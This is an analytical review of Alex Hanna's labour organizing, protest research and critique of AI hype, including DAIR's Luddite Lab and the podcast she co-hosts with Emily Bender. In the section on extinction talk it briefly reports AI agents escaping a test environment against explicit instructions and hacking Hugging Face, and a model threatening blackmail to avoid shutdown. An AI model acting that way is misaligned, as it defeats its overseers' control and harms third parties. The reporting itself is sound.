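The Luddite Lab, named after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, helps unions and other workers who want to resist AI and automation in their jobs. In her talk *The Luddite Lab Resource Hub*, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Hanna described plans for a website of case studies and strategies, and for union training sessions. The website opened on 20 May 2026 with an online event, which NCEJN advertised in *Resist AI with The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR)* as featuring workers on the front line.

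In November 2026 DAIR listed Hanna, Williams and Hannah Lipstein as the Lab's team. Park, Hanna's co-author on "Against Scale", had also worked on the Lab before she became head of Upturn, another non-profit. The team first held dozens of conversations with unionists in journalism, entertainment, nursing and other industries, and read about earlier struggles over automation. It then built a website with three main parts.

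DAIR's *Case studies* covers three unions, with two entries on National Nurses United. One is about the nurses' program of political education, and the other about the committees, controlled by registered nurses, that the union demands in every contract. The other two unions won quite different things:

- The Ziff Davis Creators Guild represents editorial staff at Mashable, PCMag and Lifehacker. Nieman Lab reported that its tentative contract of July 2024 barred the company from laying off members or cutting their base pay because of generative AI. According to CWA's *Ziff Davis Creators Guild (ZDCG) 2024 Contract Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the parent union's own case study, the bargaining committee had picked out AI as an important issue before talks began. Sports Illustrated, among others, had already used AI to produce articles under fake bylines.
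- The New York Times Tech Guild went on strike for eight days. Its contract set up a committee to discuss the effects of generative AI, which must meet twice a year if the union asks, as NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* explains.

DAIR presents all of these as successes, though a right to hold meetings is much weaker than a ban on layoffs. The organizers also talk about obstacles they met, but a union deciding whether to strike over AI could learn at least as much from one that tried and got nothing. DAIR says the stories should inspire and inform other campaigns, not give them step-by-step instructions.

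The second part, DAIR's *Primers*, launched with one primer, on myths about generative AI, productivity and job losses, and a two-page summary of it. The third is DAIR's *Resource Library*, a collection of toolkits, conversation guides and sample contract language. The team sensibly picks material organizers can act on and usually leaves out general statements of principles, although DAIR has seven principles of its own.

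One premise behind the Lab, about why AI is displacing workers, is weaker. According to an op-ed passage that DAIR reproduces in *Luddite Lab worker resource hub*, employers are replacing workers to save money and boast of being "AI-first", not because AI can do the jobs well enough. Some employers surely have those motives, but the agent in Kapoor and colleagues' trial built an iPhone app, which is the sort of work people get paid for, even if the result has flaws. The Lab's advice doesn't depend on the premise, because a ban on AI layoffs protects workers whether or not the software is any good, and workers need that protection more if the software is good.

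Little is known about how much workers use the site. DAIR says that the team has often used the library's resources in conversations about AI at work, but it publishes no figures on the site for visitors, training sessions or contracts that drew on its material. The Ziff Davis deal came almost two years before the launch, so the Lab can't take credit for it. Union contracts usually last several years, so it may be some time before anyone can identify one that the Lab helped shape.

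### Campus protests, 2012 to 2018

Hanna began researching protest as a graduate student. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Coding Protest Event Data & Studying Black Protest* names her the intellectual lead of MPEDS, the Machine-Learning Protest Event Data System. Sociologists often count protests by reading newspapers, but only one to five percent of the articles in a large news archive are relevant. MPEDS learns from articles that people have already sorted, then picks out new ones that probably mention a protest. People read those and record what happened.

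In *Constructing Relational and Verifiable Protest Event Data*, Oliver, Hanna and Lim explain why they leave the second step to people. Machines had become at least as good as humans at finding relevant articles, but they were much worse at telling a current protest from a historical one, separating several protests in one article, and noticing that two articles described the same protest. GDELT, a fully automated database, counted one Boko Haram kidnapping in Nigeria hundreds of times a day, and the news site FiveThirtyEight had to retract an analysis based on its data.

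Human coders make mistakes too. An older, hand-coded dataset includes a march of 100 people in New York that never took place, dated to the day of the Million Man March in Washington. The entry cites an article that described men in New York boarding buses to Washington and mentioned a group called One Hundred Black Men. To make such errors easier to catch, Oliver and colleagues link each protest to every article that mentions it and go over the coding several times.

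Ellen Berrey of the University of Toronto, Nathan Kim, Kristen Bass and Hanna took a similar approach to campus newspapers in the United States and Canada. According to DAIR's *Anti-racist protests*, they used machine learning and hand coding on 16,069 articles to identify 5,553 protests involving 584 universities and colleges. Bass's *Trends in U.S. and Canadian Higher Education Protest*, an earlier conference abstract, reported more than 5,600 protests at 605 institutions.

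Protests rose and fell with the academic calendar, and in both countries they were most often about how universities were run. In the United States, protests spread nationally and focused more on racism and Donald Trump's first presidency. Two of the biggest waves followed Black students' protests at the University of Missouri in 2015 and Trump's election in 2016. Canadian protests stayed within provinces and were more often about tuition, labor and austerity. The largest was the Québec student strike of 2012, which police met with extreme force. In a post about the paper, Hanna wrote that intense policing was otherwise nearly absent because administrators preferred to negotiate or wait for students to give up. She contrasted this with the policing of the 2023 and 2024 campus encampments, which the data don't cover.

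The findings cover only protests that student journalists chose to report, and the team recorded university and police responses for only some of these. Coverage can vary a lot by news source. Oliver's group at Wisconsin found that Black newspapers covered Black protests about labor and cuts to social services much more than newswires did. Student papers may likewise give extra attention to disputes with their own administrators, which would move university governance up the list.

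Hanna's use here of methods she criticizes elsewhere is less contradictory than it seems. MPEDS does one narrow job and people check the results, which is close to what Raji and colleagues recommended. She also does not object to large amounts of data as such, and DAIR's blog has a guide to collecting social media data "at scale".

DAIR's principles raise harder questions about the project. Undergraduates, generally working for course credit, did the first round of coding for the Wisconsin study of Black protest. Under the redistribution principle, a team should ask what such people get out of the work. DAIR also describes no role for student activists in choosing the campus study's research questions. The study looks more like good conventional sociology than community-rooted research.

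### Money and results

DAIR began with foundation money and still depends on it. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records a 2025 grant of $800,000 over 22 months, or about $436,000 a year. The grant is for general operating costs, so DAIR can decide how to spend it. Gebru told Communications of the ACM that most of the institute's grants had been unrestricted.

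That protects DAIR from a funder who wants to direct its projects, but not from one who stops paying. In 2021 Gebru wrote that the tech leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy. In her 2023 letter, she expected that DAIR would one day take a stand that upset someone powerful in the non-profit world and put everyone's job at risk. She has therefore looked for other income. DAIR planned at its launch to do consulting, later considered offering audits and other services, and in December 2023 hoped to test new sources of revenue over the next two years. The size of the MacArthur grant suggests that DAIR still relied heavily on foundations in 2025.

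It is also hard to tell how much good the research does. In her letter, Gebru counted 15 publications in the previous year and more than 100 talks since the launch, which measure activity. As signs of influence, she pointed out that artists had translated and shared a paper on AI art, and that some leading conferences now required documentation for datasets. That requirement owes a lot to datasheets, a form of documentation that Gebru and others had proposed before DAIR existed.

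Hanna's own standard, an improvement for a particular population, is stricter. She gave the example of a project meant to reduce online harassment of a specific group, which DAIR could judge by measuring harassment before and after. DAIR has published little evidence of that kind. A small institute can't easily show that it caused a change in a law or contract, but DAIR could find out whether anyone built housing on the vacant land in Sefala's maps.

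The principles don't settle the matter either, because DAIR frames them as questions and sets no test for failing them. Baker writes in the booklet that DAIR doesn't "have any answers", that the questions are not rules, and that they will keep changing. This flexibility is reasonable, since a project with refugees will need different arrangements from one with a journalists' union. But a team could discuss every question without changing how it works. At least one question, whether community collaborators get the same funds as researchers, has a definite answer that DAIR could publish for each project.

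In late 2026 Hanna was still Director of Research. Gebru, whose online profile still named her as DAIR's founder in August, had a memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, available to preorder. The MacArthur grant runs out between late 2026 and the autumn of 2027, depending on the month it began.

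## Public criticism of AI hype

Hanna does most of her public criticism of AI hype with Emily Bender, the linguist who began the Stochastic Parrots paper with Gebru. Their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, takes its name and format from an American television series whose characters heckle bad films. The hosts go through a blog post, forecast or video, stopping to object, and finish with a round of bad news called "Fresh AI Hell". The podcast turned three in September 2025 (Hanna and Bender, 2025) and had reached episode 89 by November 2026.

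In August 2023, Bender and Hanna published an essay in Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which urged policymakers to attend to harms such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. Their book, *The AI Con*, followed in 2025. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, quotes their definition of a "con" as "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". In the book's blurb, the publisher asks whether AI will take over the world ("no"), whether scientists have created an artificial lifeform ("they wish"), whether AI will replace all our jobs ("LOL") and whether computers will soon be better than humans at everything ("definitely not").

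The book also gives readers questions to ask about any AI product. GeekWire and Scroll.in report these:

- What task does the tool automate?
- How did its developers build it?
- Whose labor went into it, and did those people get fair pay?
- How did the developers evaluate it, and does the evaluation resemble the real task?
- Who benefits, who is harmed, and what recourse do they have?

The question about evaluation is construct validity in plain language.

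### The podcast's method

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI. A week later, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel and interrupted them. Their guest was Maréchal, a technology policy specialist.

Much of Hanna and Bender's criticism draws attention back to the people behind AI systems. One panelist, David Krueger, said the danger came from autonomous agents, not chatbots. Bender replied that an agent is a text generator that somebody has connected to other software. Hanna added that Krueger was taking accountability away from whoever decides what to connect it to. This correction is useful, and it applies whether or not the agents work well.

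Hanna and Bender's answer to another panelist, Max Tegmark, is weaker. Tegmark said that a visit to the zoo shows what happens to species that aren't the smartest. Hanna doubted that anyone can quantify intelligence, or that having more of it leads to domination, and Bender pointed out that viruses and bacteria can kill us too. But germs only show that something can be dangerous without being clever, which doesn't address Tegmark's worry about things that are clever.

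They also discussed a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Hanna called the number random. Clark's evidence included a rise in the best score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Hanna said that such tests lack validity outside the test suite, and Bender said that the answers might have been in the training data. Both are fair objections to a benchmark. But when Krueger said that leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code, Hanna called it "bullshit" and asked for evidence.

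Some evidence came a month later, when Clark and Marina Favaro wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021 to 2025. Citing the same post, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model, Claude, now wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Bender and Hanna discussed the post that November in the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), which was about Democrats' ties to the technology industry and to what the hosts call "AI safety" grifters.

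The book's questions are useful for assessing Anthropic's post. The task is writing code and the evaluation measures how much is written, but an engineer who ships eight times as much code isn't necessarily doing eight times as much research. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it stood to benefit from looking powerful. Still, Krueger had been roughly right about the code, at least at one leading company. Clark and Favaro wrote that AI able to build its successor did not yet exist and was "not inevitable", which is more restrained than the hype Hanna and Bender usually criticize.

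### Whether "AI" names anything

Hanna and Bender say that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Bender (2026) makes this argument most fully in an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*. John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. He and his co-applicants needed a label that would tie together diverse problems, appeal to a funder and distance them from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. People now apply the term to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate, match faces and generate text. In Bender's view, lumping these programs together makes separate systems, built for different purposes, look like a single thing that can learn anything.

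Confusing different kinds of AI has practical consequences. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told an interviewer that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The programs most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive ones. Large language models, which are driving the construction of data centers, use far more energy and have shown little benefit for the climate.

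Bender is right about the word, but the claim that the systems are all purpose-built is out of date. A single general-purpose model can now translate, write software and work on mathematical proofs. Programs that predict protein shapes are still a different kind of system, so it still makes sense to ask which system a speaker means, although the answer is now more often the same one.

Luccioni and LaCroix accept the premise but criticize protesters against AI, whose posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use as if these were all one enemy. They argue that this reinforces the companies' picture of AI as a single, autonomous and very powerful thing, and hides the people responsible for each system. They also expect laws that govern "AI" in general to fail, and prefer laws aimed at particular uses.

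This criticism only partly applies to Hanna. Her book's questions are about one tool at a time, and Bender told GeekWire that people should judge automation case by case. But the title *The AI Con* is a blanket condemnation, as is Hanna's remark in Bianet's *'We need not AI but technology that works for people'* that "I don't think we need 'AI.'" It is also unclear whether vague protest helps the industry. Luccioni and LaCroix don't measure this, and they list places, including San Francisco and Thailand, that have temporarily halted data center construction, which residents can oppose without defining AI.

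### What the systems can do

Developments in 2026 have weakened Hanna's claim that companies exaggerate AI's abilities more than her other criticisms. In their Scientific American essay, Hanna and Bender wrote that large language models have no understanding of their output, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. Hanna told Bianet that the models repeat their training data in different configurations. She and Bender also think that companies support their claims with bad tests. Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, cites Google's boast that its Med-PaLM system had passed a medical licensing exam. Hanna and Bender say that it hadn't, and that building a system to pass multiple-choice exams is a poor way to make useful medical technology.

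On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

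The usual objections to benchmarks don't apply here. There was no existing proof for Claude to memorize, and proving a theorem is the task itself, not a stand-in for it. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Philosophers can still debate whether Claude understands the proof, but it is no longer reasonable to say that such systems can't reason, or that they only rearrange what they have read.

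The book's skepticism about AI in science needs revising too. In a favorable review, Eye reports that Bender and Hanna challenge the idea that AI could speed up research. They argue that its promoters think science is only about ideas and forget that it depends on communities of practice. Such a community did check the Riemann proof, but Claude had helped to find it.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has studied a wider range of work, most of it software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) reported on models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder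 tasks with checkable answers. Hanna's objection about validity is stronger here than in mathematics, since a hospital or a law firm can't do much with a system that succeeds half the time, and much of their work can't be checked against known answers. The objection limits what can be concluded from the figure about other jobs, but it doesn't account for the increase.

On the podcast, Bender had asked how to show policymakers the number of "ridiculous predictions" that hadn't come true. Benjamin Todd did a similar count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scoring 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who had assumed they were exaggerating wildly would have done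 badly. Eighteen months is a short period, and the results can't show whether Clark will be right about 2028.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

Hanna and Bender think people who promise superintelligence and people who warn of extinction are helping the same companies. Both groups assume that overwhelmingly powerful AI is on its way. Bender says on the podcast that superintelligence is "never gonna happen", and the show notes for Bender and Hanna (2025), in *AGI*, describe the AI 2027 scenario as science fiction. In the essay, they argue that executives' warnings direct regulators toward imaginary scenarios and away from the damage the companies' products already do. Luccioni and LaCroix explain that a company that says its product could destroy civilization is also saying that the product is immensely powerful and therefore valuable, and that strict licensing rules might then keep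 out smaller competitors.

Phillips (2026) replied from the left in the Jacobin article *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*. Phillips names Bender and Hanna as perhaps the most vocal people making the charge of "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps those who sell it. Phillips writes that the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" was never that there are no wolves. Many of those raising the alarm don't profit from AI, including independent academics, the UK's AI Security Institute and the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to banks. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the danger, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone and that this is "not a marketing stunt".

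Phillips could also point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, got onto the internet against explicit instructions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two months earlier, Bender had dismissed an experiment in which a model threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down, calling it interactive fiction. That description doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident, which was a real attack. Luccioni and LaCroix answer that this was a security failure at OpenAI, and that calling the agents "rogue" lets the company avoid ordinary liability. They are right about liability, but the agents can still be dangerous even if OpenAI is to blame.

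Hanna and Bender are right that companies have an interest in these warnings, but that doesn't make the warnings false. Some people who believe them want things the industry would hate. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, for example, plan to ban superintelligent AI permanently, which is what Phillips was writing about. Worrying about extinction also doesn't necessarily crowd out other concerns. Maréchal told Hanna and Bender that Sanders had held an impressive press conference on AI with nurses', teachers' and auto workers' unions a few weeks before the panel. Hanna complained that on the panel he mentioned labor and data centers only in asides. That is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but a much smaller one than the claim that the danger is made up.

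### Present harms and the bubble

The evidence for harm to workers and marginalized people is better. The Scientific American essay lists discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, wage theft by management software, and traumatic, badly paid work labeling toxic material. It also describes employers who lay off staff and hire them back at lower pay to correct a machine's output. Hanna told Bianet that this was already happening to graphic and video game designers.

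In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Working 9 to Hype* (2026), Hanna and Bender argue that chief executives who attribute layoffs to AI are distracting people from job discrimination and the spread of gig work. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a figure of more than 100,000 American job cuts in 2026 for which employers named AI as a reason. Hanna and Bender's argument is a good reason to treat that figure with caution, because some of those jobs would have been cut anyway.

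Present harms can be serious without later ones being imaginary, so it doesn't follow that these harms, "and not" the possibility of extinction, are the real threat, as the essay states. The essay's claim about workers also fits awkwardly with its claim about abilities, because the more work AI can do, the more people stand to lose their jobs to it.

Hanna argues that AI is a bubble. She told Bianet that investors had put in massive amounts of capital "with very little to show for it", and that the venture capital firm Sequoia thought the technology would need about $600 billion in revenue to pay off. She also said on a podcast that AI investments make up 75% of the world economy, which can't be right; she may have misspoken.

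"Very little to show for it" is now out of date. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue (a recent month's sales projected over a year) at $47 billion in May 2026 and above $65 billion in July. Todd put the combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. But that is about a sixth of Sequoia's figure, and the amount companies need has presumably risen since, because they have kept investing. Revenue also isn't profit, and AI can be very useful and still be a bad investment at the price people paid.

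Benefits to the wider economy are harder to find. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. Growth would be faster in a productivity boom. But these figures can't isolate AI's effect, and firms may need years to reorganize around a new tool.

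Studies of individual workplaces have been discouraging too, but many are old by the standards of this field. Hurst's (2025) notes to a radio interview, *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"*, linked to a study of 25,000 workers in which AI users saved about 3% of their time. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an experiment in which programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer with them. That experiment tested tools from early 2025, when METR's time horizon was about an hour. Hanna therefore has a better case on the economy than on AI's abilities, though new studies could change that quickly.

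### Hype as a problem of power

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) argue in *Deconstructing AI Hype* that hype is a problem, whether or not its claims are accurate, because it entrenches the AI industry. It concentrates money and power there, spreads AI quickly through other sectors and leaves the public with little say. They therefore recommend contestation as the remedy, rather than teaching people how AI works. Contestation means undermining the legitimacy of those who spread hype and organizing to pursue other directions for AI.

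This claim holds up much better against the evidence of 2026 than Hanna and Bender's claim about AI's abilities. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show that Anthropic should have more power. If anything, it makes the question of who controls such systems more urgent.

Accuracy is harder to leave out than Chowdhary and colleagues suggest. "Hype" is an odd word for a company's accurate claim that its software can do a job, even if the claim makes the company richer. Critics who try to discredit executives by saying that their predictions are wrong will lose credibility when the predictions come true.

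Much of *The AI Con* is about power. Scroll.in's reviewer thought the book was strongest when it focused on the corporations, business models and people around the technology rather than the technology itself, and called its question about who benefits and who is harmed a solid starting point. Inside Story highlighted its advice about language, such as not calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" because the word trivializes mental illness and implies that the program perceives something. GeekWire found hardly anything complimentary about AI in the book. Phillips, the harshest of these critics, objects to Hanna and Bender's confidence that the danger is a scam. They could drop that claim to certainty and still ask every question on their list.
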